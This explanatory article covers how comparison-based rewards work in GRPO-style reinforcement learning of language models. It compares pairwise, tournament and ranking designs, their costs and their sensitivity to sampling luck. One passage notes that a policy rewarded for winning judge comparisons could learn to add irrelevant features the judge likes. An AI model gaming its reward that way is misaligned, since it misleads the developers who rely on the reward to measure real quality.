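# How reliable comparison-based rewards are in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

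## What is a comparison-based reward?

A comparison-based reward depends on how a language model's answer compares with other answers, usually ones the same model has just written to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a late stage of training, the model answers many prompts, a program or another model grades each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded answers more probable. The grade is the reward. For a maths problem with a known solution, a short script can produce the grade by checking the final answer. No script can check a travel plan or a research report, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. They can ask it to score each answer separately or to compare several answers to the same prompt.

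The difference affects how to read a training log. When a script checks maths answers, a rise in the average reward from 0.25 to 0.75 means that the model's success rate on the training problems has risen from 25% to 75%. When the reward comes from comparisons, the average may be unable to rise even if the answers improve greatly, because of how rewards are calculated within each training step.

### One training step

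In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system that chooses actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, so sampling twice usually gives two different answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on maths problems, relies on this variation. For each prompt in a batch, the policy generates a group of K answers (K was 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and 8 is a common choice), and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm converts the K rewards into K advantages, which the optimiser uses to update the policy. The next batch starts with fresh samples from the updated policy.

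An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, where the baseline is some estimate of what the policy normally earns on that prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. At zero the answer adds nothing to the update. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method from which GRPO descends, gets its baseline from an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, that has to learn to predict rewards. GRPO saves that cost by using the mean reward of the group. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, m the mean of the K rewards and s their standard deviation, the advantage is

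Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s, where s² is the average of (rⱼ − m)² over the K answers.

Every token of answer i carries the same Aᵢ. Leaving aside the usual safeguards against oversized steps, the update is the average over the group of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ), where π(yᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to answer yᵢ, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The advantage therefore sets both the sign and the strength of the push. If all K rewards are equal, every rᵢ − m is zero, and the group is silent: the prompt teaches the policy nothing in that step. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to s, so that a silent group does not cause a division by zero.)

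The division by s is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), that drops it and keeps

Aᵢ = rᵢ − m.

The objection is that s differs from prompt to prompt. Where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, the rewards hardly vary, so s is small and dividing by it inflates the advantages. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, one prompt's update equals a contrast between its right and wrong answers, multiplied by s if the algorithm divides by s and by s² if it does not. With K = 8, a group with four correct answers has s = 0.5, and a group with one correct answer has s = 0.33. For an equally large contrast, the second group's update is 66% as large as the first's under GRPO, which divides by s, but only 44% as large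 under Dr. GRPO, which does not. Whether that reduction is desirable is less clear. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a hard problem which only a few samples solve may be the one worth learning from.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is a closely related method that *Back to Basics* (2024) tested on language models. Its baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other K − 1 answers, so its advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO multiplied by K/(K − 1).

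### An absolute reward with a relative advantage

All of these formulas are relative: they set an answer against its group. It does not follow that the reward is relative too.

In the maths experiments of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final result and 0 otherwise. Suppose that early in such a run, two of eight answers to a problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Later in the run, six of eight answers to the same problem are correct. The mean is now 0.75 and the standard deviation is still 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.58. A correct answer still earns a reward of 1, but its advantage is smaller because more of the other answers are also correct.

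The advantages add up to zero in every group, including these two, so their average can't show progress. The average reward, which rose from 0.25 to 0.75, does measure the answers themselves. It is the success rate on the training prompts, though sampling noise and the quality of the checker affect it. It doesn't measure success on prompts outside the training set.

Subtracting the group mean is also harmless when an answer's reward depends only on that answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical argument: the rewards of the other answers in the group are independent of that answer, and subtracting their mean makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

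Reward models also belong in this case, even though developers train them on comparisons, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The finished model reads a single answer and returns a single number. Unless someone retrains the model during the run, an answer gets the same number regardless of which other answers are being scored. The number may be a poor guide to quality, but it is a pointwise score, and its average can rise or fall.

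### A reward that is itself relative

Suppose a policy writes a group of four travel plans, A, B, C and D, for the same request, and a judge compares all six pairs. The judge prefers A to B, C and D; B to C and D; and C to D. Each plan's reward is its within-group win rate, the share of its three comparisons that it wins.

| Plan | Wins | Win rate (reward) | Reward minus mean | Divided by 0.373 |
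|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1/2 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +1/6 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1.34 |

The mean win rate is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so the last two columns hold the advantages without and with the division. (Code that computes the standard deviation with K − 1 in place of K gets 0.430, and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

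Suppose that a thousand training steps later the policy writes four new plans for the same request, all far better than the old ones, and the judge again ranks them A, B, C, D. Every number in the table stays the same. The new D gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.34 even if it is easily better than the old A, which got a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.34. The log would also be identical if all four plans had become worse but kept their order.

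The average reward could not have changed. Each of the six comparisons has exactly one winner and adds 1/3 to the winner's reward, so the four rewards sum to 2 and their mean is 1/2. For any K, the mean within-group win rate stays at 1/2 throughout training as long as the judge names one winner in every comparison.

A strict ranking also fixes the spread. With four answers and no ties or cycles, the win rates are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in some order, so s is always 0.373. Dividing by s multiplies every advantage by 2.68, which amounts to a larger learning rate. The dispute over how Dr. GRPO treats easy and hard prompts doesn't apply here, because no group's rewards are more lopsided than another's. Every group also produces an update, and four almost identical plans ranked on a trivial difference get the same advantages as four plans of very different quality.

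Suppose a judge had instead scored the plans one at a time, giving the early ones 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the late ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. After centring and division, the advantages would be ±1.34 and ±0.45 on both occasions, identical to those from the win rates. But the average reward in the log would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, whereas in the comparison run it would be 0.5 both times. Pointwise rewards include the level of quality, which is lost only when the algorithm computes the advantages, while comparison-based rewards never include it.

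A reward is group-dependent if the reward for a given answer can change when the other answers in its group are replaced. Gao and colleagues write an ordinary reward as r = f(y), where y is the answer, and a group-dependent one as r = r(y; the other answers). The range of the scores doesn't determine which kind a reward is. In OpenPipe's *RULER*, a ready-made reward function for training agents, a judge model reads all the attempts at a task together and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The average score can vary, but a middling attempt may well score higher beside three failures than beside three excellent attempts, so a change in the average has no fixed meaning.

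In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute the reward from repeated knockout rounds among the answers to one query. They state that this reward measures how an answer performs against the other samples, not its absolute quality, and they decline to infer convergence from the reward curve. The argument that subtracting a baseline is harmless also fails when rewards depend on the group. If an answer can lower its groupmates' rewards by beating them, their mean reward is no longer independent of that answer, and Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting that mean then changes what the training optimises.

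### Why developers use comparisons

Despite these drawbacks, people use comparisons partly out of necessity. Open-ended tasks such as travel planning and report writing have no reference answer for a script to check, so a judge has to supply the reward, and the remaining choice is how to question the judge.

Yang and colleagues argue against scoring each answer separately because a judge has to reduce a long report and a list of criteria to one number, and a 0.7 on one query may not mean the same quality as a 0.7 on another, or as a 0.7 later in training. They add that a policy soon learns to satisfy the easy criteria, after which scores on those criteria no longer separate good answers from better ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this a collapse of discrimination. As the policy improves, the scores within a group fall within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9, where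 the differences are hardly larger than the judge's noise. GRPO then magnifies that noise by dividing by a small s. They argue that comparisons are more stable, citing earlier work in decision theory.

OpenPipe's documentation gives two reasons for comparing answers. Ranking several solutions is easier for a language model than scoring each in isolation, and GRPO normalises rewards within the group anyway, so only the relative rankings matter. The second reason is slightly overstated, because GRPO's normalisation removes the level and scale of the rewards but preserves their relative spacing. For example, the middle answer gets an advantage of zero when the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but +0.56 when they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, even though the ranking is the same.

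There is some evidence that comparisons work better, but it is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. The untrained model scored 32.13. After one pass through the training data, the run rewarded with pairwise win rates scored 46.25, and the best run using absolute scores reached 42.79. After the second pass the gap had closed, with 50.57 for win rates and 50.71 for the best absolute-score method. The tournament methods that Yang and colleagues proposed scored higher than both. The same judge model produced the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

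However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score each answer separately. Adding irrelevant features that the judge liked to a weaker answer could reverse the judge's preference, while absolute scores stayed closer to actual quality. This is a concern for training because a policy rewarded for winning comparisons could learn to add such features.

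## How are comparisons turned into a number for each answer?

GRPO requires a reward for every answer in a group, but a judge that compares two answers only produces a preference between those two. Developers have to decide which answers to compare and how to combine the results. Every comparison requires a call to a judge model, which is often much larger than the policy, so most developers try to use few comparisons.

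The call counts in this section all assume a group of eight answers (K = 8) and one judge call per comparison. Judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Developers can guard against this by presenting each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

### Comparing every pair

A round-robin compares every pair of answers, as in the travel-plan example. Eight answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so the judge needs 28 calls, or 56 in both orders. The reward is again the within-group win rate:

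rᵢ = (number of answers that i beats) / (K − 1).

In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues ask the judge for a quality score for each of the two answers instead of the name of a winner. The judge sees the pair in both orders, the algorithm adds up the two scores that each answer received, and the higher total wins. A tie counts as a win for neither side. The algorithm then sorts the answers by win rate and gives them evenly spaced rewards:

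rᵢ = 1 − (rank of i) / (K − 1), where the best answer has rank 0.

For eight answers, the rewards are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps of 0.44. If the judge's preferences form a consistent order, the ranking step changes nothing, because the win rates already equal these rewards. It changes the rewards when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat the other five answers. Each of the three has a win rate of 6/7, but the ranking step gives them rewards of 1, 6/7 and 5/7.

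*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has the judge compare each pair in the round-robin on one item of a rubric (a list of criteria) at a time, so every answer gets a separate win rate for each item. Training starts with one item and adds others later. The newest item carries half of the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with four items the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. If every item needs its own call, four items raise the number of calls from 28 to 112. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so it stays the same throughout the run.

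The policy can also judge its own answers during training. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model in training for software engineering compares pairs of its own attempts at a task. Both attempts already pass all the tests, so a test-based reward would treat them as equal. The model is prompted to pick the one that shows better debugging and editing behaviour. Every ten training steps, the experimenters checked 200 of these judgments against those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally 0.6 to 0.7 on macro F1, where guessing between two equally common options would score about 0.5, and it declined somewhat late in training. The trained models continued to improve on the final tests, but with this design the standard of judgment changes as the policy changes.

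### Comparing with one reference answer

Comparing every answer with the same reference takes far fewer judge calls, only K − 1 = 7. In one ArenaRL design, the policy writes the reference answer, called the anchor, by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. It writes the other seven with the usual randomness. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor and scores both answers. The algorithm then averages the anchor's seven scores and ranks all eight answers by score.

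Zhang and colleagues note that this design measures how far an answer surpasses the anchor but can miss small differences between two sampled answers. The judge scores those two answers in separate calls and never compares them directly, so their ranking depends on the judge using its scale consistently, which is one of the things comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) draws the reference at random from the group. According to Zhang and colleagues, each of the other answers then gets one of two advantages, positive if it beats the reference and negative if it doesn't. The method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, needs no group mean or standard deviation because the advantages already have an expected value of zero. The answer and the reference come from the same policy, so before the draw each is equally likely to be the better one. If a win counts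 as +1 and a loss as −1, the expected advantage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

This holds on average over many draws, but not within one group. The other seven answers all get −1 if the reference happens to be the best of the eight, and +1 if it is the worst.

Both kinds of reference come from the current policy and improve when it improves, so neither provides a fixed standard, unlike an anchor that developers choose before training and leave unchanged.

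### Knockout and Swiss tournaments

Sports-style tournament formats fall between the 7 comparisons of an anchor and the 28 of a round-robin. A simple knockout ranks eight answers with seven comparisons, but an unlucky draw can pair the two best answers in the first round and eliminate one of them. ArenaRL's main design, seeded single elimination, uses seven more comparisons to avoid this.

1. The judge compares the seven sampled answers with the greedy anchor, as above. The resulting scores give all eight answers a seed from 1 (best) to 8.
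2. Seed 1 plays seed 8, 2 plays 7, 3 plays 6 and 4 plays 5. The bracket keeps seeds 1 and 2 apart until the final.
3. The four winners play two semi-finals and a final. Together with the opening round this makes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 matches.
4. The algorithm ranks the answers by the round they reached. Among answers that went out in the same round, a higher accumulated score from the judge decides, and this score includes the seeding comparison.
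5. The ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, as in ArenaRL's round-robin.

The tournament needs 14 comparisons in total, half as many as a round-robin. The difference grows with the group size, since K answers need 2(K − 1) comparisons in the tournament and K(K − 1)/2 in a round-robin, or 30 and 120 at K = 16. However, half of the answers play only one match after the seeding. These four answers lose in the opening round, and their order from fifth to eighth place depends on scores that the judge gave in separate calls against different opponents.

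Zhang and colleagues also tried two formats without seeding. Double elimination removes an answer only after its second loss and needs about as many comparisons as the seeded knockout. A Swiss tournament eliminates no answers. With eight answers, it has three rounds of four comparisons, 12 in all, and each round pairs answers with the same record of wins and losses. The final ranking depends on each answer's wins and its opponents' wins.

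### How well the cheaper designs worked

To compare the five designs, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to plan trips using search and navigation tools. They first fine-tuned it on example solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with K = 8 and the larger model Qwen3-Max as the judge. Their benchmark, Open-Travel, has 250 test requests in five categories. For evaluation, Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet each compared the trained model's work on each request with a fixed solution by a strong commercial model. The score is the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the trained model won.

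| Training | Comparisons per group | Score on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | none | 16.4 |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded tournament came within 0.4 points of the round-robin with half as many comparisons. This result is encouraging but imprecise. With 250 requests, chance alone produces an error of roughly three points in each score, if every request is treated as an independent win or loss. The averages also hide differences between categories that partly cancel out. The seeded tournament scored higher on searches for nearby places (69.9 against 66.3) and one-day trips (34.9 against 32.1), but much lower on routes with several stops (16.9 against 23.3). The scores also measure the performance of the trained models, not how often the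 two designs would rank the same eight answers in the same order.

The seeded tournament's advantage over pointwise rewards was much larger. With K = 16, the tournament reached 41.8 on Open-Travel. GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge model stayed at 16.4, the model's score before reinforcement learning. On Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 research tasks, the tournament scored 64.3 and pointwise GRPO scored 25.2, with K = 8.

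Two features of the experiment make these gaps hard to interpret. First, the ArenaRL judge saw the whole attempt, including the reasoning and tool use, while the judge for pointwise GRPO saw only the final answer. Part of the gain may come from giving the judge more information. Second, the score on the research tasks covers only attempts that ended in a valid answer. The ArenaRL model finished 99% of these tasks and the GRPO model 17%, so the GRPO model's score of 25.2 is based on only about 17 reports. ArenaRL's main benefit on these tasks may have been training the model to finish its reports before running out of context.

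*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removed the difference in what the judge reads by training the same base model with two methods whose judge compared only final answers. Pref-GRPO, a round-robin method first used for image generation, scored 32.2 on Open-Travel, and Writing-Zero scored 25.8. Both were well above the 16.4 of pointwise GRPO. ArenaRL scored 35.9, although it started without the fine-tuning on examples that the other methods received. So comparisons seem to help on this benchmark even without the extra information, and comparing each answer with all the others worked better than comparing it with a random one.

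Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators throughout, so some of the improvement could reflect that model's particular biases. The automatic evaluations agreed with human ones in 73.9% of cases. ArenaRL also led on three public writing benchmarks, where a model scored each text. It averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for pointwise GRPO.

Group size also made a large difference. ArenaRL scored 20.8 on Open-Travel with K = 2, 32.5 with K = 8 and 41.8 with K = 16. In a larger group, each answer is compared against more answers, but the policy also gets more attempts at each request and so a better chance of producing a good answer. These two effects can't be separated in this experiment.

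### Adding up repeated tournaments

Yang and colleagues' Tournament-GRPO runs M tournaments to reduce the effect of chance in how answers are grouped. Each tournament starts with all eight answers, which the algorithm shuffles and divides into small heats. In each heat, the judge reads the answers with the rubric and selects a fixed number of winners, which get one point each and advance to the next round.

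They tested two tournament formats with K = 8 answers. In heats of two with one winner, a tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. The champion gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four answers none. In heats of four with two winners, a tournament takes 3 calls, because two opening heats leave four answers and one more heat selects the final two. The final two get two points each, the two answers eliminated in the second round get one each, and the other four get none.

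A single tournament therefore leaves half of the answers tied at zero. Repetition can separate them, because an answer that met the strongest rival in one draw may meet a weaker one in the next. If sᵢ is the number of points that answer i has collected over all M tournaments, its reward is

rᵢ = (sᵢ − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s).

Suppose that after three tournaments with heats of two the totals are 8, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The rewards are 1, 0.625, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0 and 0. Unlike ArenaRL's ranks, they preserve some information about distance, since the winner's lead over second place is three times as large as second place's lead over third. But the best answer gets 1 and the worst 0 in every group, whether eight points separate them or two. (The published formula also adds the usual tiny constant to the denominator.)

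The training reward also has an absolute component, which is 1 if the answer is in the required format and 0 otherwise. The tournament scores of the best and worst answers differ by the same amount, so a first-place answer with a formatting error gets the same total reward as a correctly formatted answer that came last.

M repeats take 7M calls with heats of two, or 3M with heats of four. Yang and colleagues tried values of M from 1 to 8, and more repeats did not reliably produce a better model. With heats of two, four repeats take 28 calls, as many as a round-robin, and eight take 56. With heats of four, eight repeats take 24 calls, but each call must fit four long reports into one prompt.

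### Scoring the whole group in one call

RULER reduces the number of judge calls to one by having the judge score all the attempts at a task together. OpenPipe's software first removes any opening text that the attempts share, to save tokens. The judge then writes a short explanation and a score for each attempt, following either a general rubric or one that the developer supplies. The scores go into GRPO as rewards without further processing.

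In OpenPipe's example, a judge scores three responses to a request for a joke about computers. It gives 0.9 to a joke about crashing at parties, 0.5 to a one-word pun, and 0.1 to a fact about the colour of the sky. The judge chooses the gaps between the scores, whereas a ranking would fix them in advance.

OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts per group and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge, which limits the saving. A faulty call also affects the whole group, whereas in a round-robin it would affect one pair out of 28. If the call fails outright, the software can drop the group from training. OpenPipe reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks, but RULER is OpenPipe's own product.

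### Keeping only the order of pointwise scores

Some methods rank answers without comparing them directly. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the algorithm keeps only the order of the scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that this order should be more trustworthy than the distances between scores, because reward models learn from preferences that don't record how much better one answer was.

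GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) turns the order directly into advantages, evenly spaced from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(ρᵢ − 1) / (K − 1), where ρᵢ is the rank of answer i, counted from 1.

With eight answers, the values are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. Computing them takes eight reward-model scores and no comparisons. The scores are still pointwise, so their average can be logged. Choi and colleagues plot this average for both training and validation prompts.

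GOPO was used to train models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, and GPT-5 compared the results with those of GRPO after the same number of steps. GOPO's win rate was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. But its advantages are larger, with a mean square of 1.71 for K = 8, while GRPO's normalisation fixes the mean square at 1. Choi and colleagues link the larger updates to the policy moving away from its starting point faster, so some of the speedup may come from their size rather than from ranking.

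Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR) addresses a different problem. When a checker marks answers as right or wrong, a group of answers gives no learning signal unless it contains both right and wrong ones. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that during GRPO training with such rewards, fewer than 40% of the prompts still gave a learning signal late in the run.

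A ranking prevents silent groups because it always puts one answer above another. For tasks without a checker, RLRR uses the same evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0 as ArenaRL. For maths and logic, it adds a small bonus to the checker's verdict:

rᵢ = cᵢ + τ · tanh(K/ρᵢ − 1), where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Since tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and τ is 0.1, the best answer gets a bonus of about 0.1 and the last gets 0. A correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But when all eight answers are correct, their rewards lie between 1 and 1.1, and if GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, the last answer gets an advantage of −1.58 despite being correct. RLRR therefore keeps a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above +0.001.

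The order can come from an ordinary reward model or from the Ranking Reward Model, which reads four answers together and returns their order, so eight answers need two calls. The algorithm then merges the two orders, putting correct answers before wrong ones and, among the correct ones, shorter before longer.

Little of the gain may depend on the ranking itself. When Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each class, the average score over four maths benchmarks was 37.5, compared with 36.3 for GRPO and 38.0 for the Ranking Reward Model. About 1.2 points of the Ranking Reward Model's 1.7-point gain over GRPO could therefore be achieved without any information about which correct answer was better. The cut-off may explain this. In a group of correct answers, it keeps the positive advantages and removes nearly all of the negative ones, so the update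 makes correct answers more probable even if their order is arbitrary.

On writing tasks, converting the scores of two existing reward models into ranks raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's results by 0.8 and 1.6 points, to 73.6 and 74.7. The same model reached 81.3 when trained with the Ranking Reward Model. Letting the reward model read the answers side by side apparently helped more than discarding the distances between scores, although the Ranking Reward Model also had different training data.

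### Costs side by side

The number of judge calls is only a rough guide to how many tokens and how much time a method uses. In the ArenaFlow experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on eight groups of 16 answers. Pointwise GRPO used 128 judge calls and 0.29 million tokens, ArenaRL used 240 calls and 1.52 million tokens, and the round-robin used 960 calls and 3.87 million tokens. Reported training times were 57, 76 and 122 minutes, respectively. The round-robin needed 7.5 times as many calls as pointwise scoring but took only about twice as long, presumably because generating the answers takes much of the time and many judge calls can run at once.

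| Design | Judge calls for K = 8 | What the judge compares each answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin win rate | 28, or 56 in both orders | All seven other answers |
| ArenaRL, anchor | 7, or 14 in both orders | One greedy answer from the current policy |
| Writing-Zero | 7 | One answer drawn at random from the group |
| ArenaRL, seeded single elimination | 14, or 28 in both orders | The greedy answer, then one to three opponents |
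| ArenaRL, double elimination | 14, or 28 in both orders | Opponents until the second defeat |
| ArenaRL, Swiss tournament | 12, or 24 in both orders | Three opponents with similar records |
| Tournament-GRPO, heats of two | 7 per repeat | One to three opponents per repeat |
| Tournament-GRPO, heats of four | 3 per repeat | Three other answers in each heat |
| RULER | 1 | The whole group in one prompt |
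| RLRR with the Ranking Reward Model | 2 | Three other answers in the same call |
| GOPO, or RLRR with an ordinary reward model | 8 separate scores | Nothing; the algorithm sorts the scores afterwards |

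## How much does the reward depend on which answers are compared?

Suppose the policy writes the same travel plan, word for word, in two groups of eight. The plan's within-group win rate may be 6/7 in one group and 3/7 in the other, because the other seven plans differ. The Tournament-GRPO paper (Yang et al.) gives three reasons why an answer's opponents change: sampling, grouping and updates to the policy. Sampling and grouping change rewards even if the policy stays the same and the judge never makes a mistake. The calculations below assume such a policy and judge, so all the variation is due to chance.

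### The luck of the sample

Let p be the probability that a given answer beats a fresh answer from the policy to the same prompt. An answer with p = 0.7 is better than 70% of what the policy writes. In a round-robin it meets K − 1 independent samples, so its number of wins behaves like the number of heads in K − 1 tosses of a biased coin. Its win rate therefore has

expected value p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p) / (K − 1)).

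Gao and colleagues call an answer's expected reward over random groupmates its "own value". Here the own value is p for any group size, but the spread of rewards around it depends on K. The last column of the table gives the probability that an answer with p = 0.7 wins fewer than half of its comparisons. When that happens, its advantage is negative and the update makes the answer less probable.

| Group size K | Standard deviation of the win rate | Chance of a negative advantage |
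|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.17 | 13% |
| 16 | 0.12 | 5% |

With eight answers, training pushes the policy away from this fairly good answer about one time in eight. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many opponents. The choice of opponents hardly affects the best and worst answers, because they win or lose nearly every comparison.

If no two answers are equally good, this sampling noise accounts for 2/(K + 1) of the total variance in win rates, or 40% at K = 4, 22% at K = 8 and 12% at K = 16. The rest comes from real differences between answers. In this case p is the answer's percentile, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12. Sampling adds a variance of p(1 − p)/(K − 1), which averages 1/(6(K − 1)) over all answers. Because the expected win rate is p, these errors average out over many groups and mainly slow training down.

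Using a single random reference, as Writing-Zero does, is riskier. One comparison decides the sign of the advantage, so an answer with p = 0.7 gets a negative advantage 30% of the time, regardless of group size. ArenaRL's greedy anchor changes only when the policy does, which removes the randomness of drawing a reference. But ArenaRL converts the results into ranks, and an answer's rank still depends on the other samples.

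With pointwise rewards, the luck of which other answers are sampled affects the baseline instead of the reward. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 70% of the time, and a correct answer always gets a reward of 1. The baseline, which is the mean reward of the seven other answers, then has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 7) = 0.17, the same as in the table. With win rates, the baseline stays at 1/2 and the reward fluctuates, so a single logged reward is weak evidence about the answer that received it.

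### The luck of the draw

Knockout tournaments add a second kind of luck. If the judge makes no errors, the second-best of eight answers can lose only to the best one, so its number of wins depends on when they meet. In a random draw, they meet in the first round with probability 1/7, in the second with probability 2/7, and in the final with probability 4/7, which gives the second-best answer zero, one or two wins respectively.

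In Tournament-GRPO with heats of two, each win is worth one point. The best answer always gets three points and the worst gets none. After rescaling, the second-best answer's reward from one tournament can be 0, 1/3 or 2/3, whereas a round-robin would always give it 6/7.

Repeating the tournament averages out the effect of random pairings, but the average differs from the round-robin reward. An answer wins its first match if its opponent is worse, and its second if it is the best of four. Calculating the probability of each win for every rank gives the following rewards.

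| Rank in the group | Round-robin | Average over many knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Knockout tournaments concentrate the reward on the winner more than round-robins do. After GRPO's normalisation, the best answer has an advantage of +2.32 and the second-best +0.61 in a knockout, compared with +1.53 and +1.09 in a round-robin.

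Repeating the knockout also can't remove the variation that comes from which answers were sampled, because every repeat uses the same eight. For the answer that beats 70% of the policy's output, the reward's standard deviation across groups is 0.31 with one knockout, 0.24 with four and 0.22 with an unlimited number. Reducing it below 0.22 requires sampling more answers.

Tournament-GRPO's other format, in which two answers advance from each heat of four, has a different weakness. If the judge makes no errors, the best two answers always advance, even when they are in the same heat, so their results don't depend on the draw. But they also finish every tournament with the same number of points, so repeating the tournament would never show which is better.

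Zhang and colleagues found that both single and double elimination are highly sensitive to the initial pairings, which is why ArenaRL seeds its bracket. Double elimination lets the second-best answer recover from a loss to the best one, but the third-best can still be eliminated early if it meets both.

Training results don't yet show how much this luck matters in practice. With heats of two, Yang and colleagues obtained these scores on Deep Research Bench.

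| Repeats | After the first pass through the data | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Three repeats gave the best score after the first pass and the worst after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different tournament designs suit different stages of training. However, they trained only once with each setting, so ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

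### Small differences at full weight

Rankings ignore the size of the differences between answers. Scores record it, but later steps can discard it. Suppose a judge scores one plan in a group of eight at 0.82 and the other seven at 0.80. A second group is identical except that a failure scoring 0.10 replaces one of the plans that scored 0.80.

| Group | Score | Reward rescaled from worst (0) to best (1) | GRPO advantage |
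|---|---|---|---|
| Without the failure | 0.82 | 1 | +2.65 |
| | 0.80 | 0 | −0.38 |
| With the failure | 0.82 | 1 | +0.45 |
| | 0.80 | 0.97 | +0.37 |
| | 0.10 | 0 | −2.64 |

In the first group, the advantages depend entirely on a difference of 0.02. One failure reduces the best plan's advantage by more than four-fifths and turns the advantages of the 0.80 plans from negative to positive, although none of these plans has changed.

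Tournament-GRPO rescales the tournament rewards, adds the format reward, and then divides by s. The rescaling therefore affects how much the tournament counts relative to formatting. Without the format reward, the division would cancel the rescaling, because shifting or stretching all the rewards in a group leaves the normalised advantages unchanged.

### Silent groups

When a checker marks answers right or wrong, an answer's reward no longer depends on its group, but its advantage does. If k of the K answers are correct, the standard deviation is s = √(k(K − k))/K, and the GRPO advantages are

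+√((K − k)/k) for a correct answer and −√(k/(K − k)) for a wrong one.

In a group of eight answers, a correct answer gets +2.65 if it is the only correct one and +0.38 if six others are also correct. If all eight are correct, the standard deviation s is zero and the group's rewards provide no training signal.

The probability of a silent group follows directly. Let p now be the policy's success rate on the prompt. The samples are independent, so all K are correct with probability p^K and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. The silent-group rate is the sum,

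p^K + (1 − p)^K.

| Success rate p | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | below 0.1% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |

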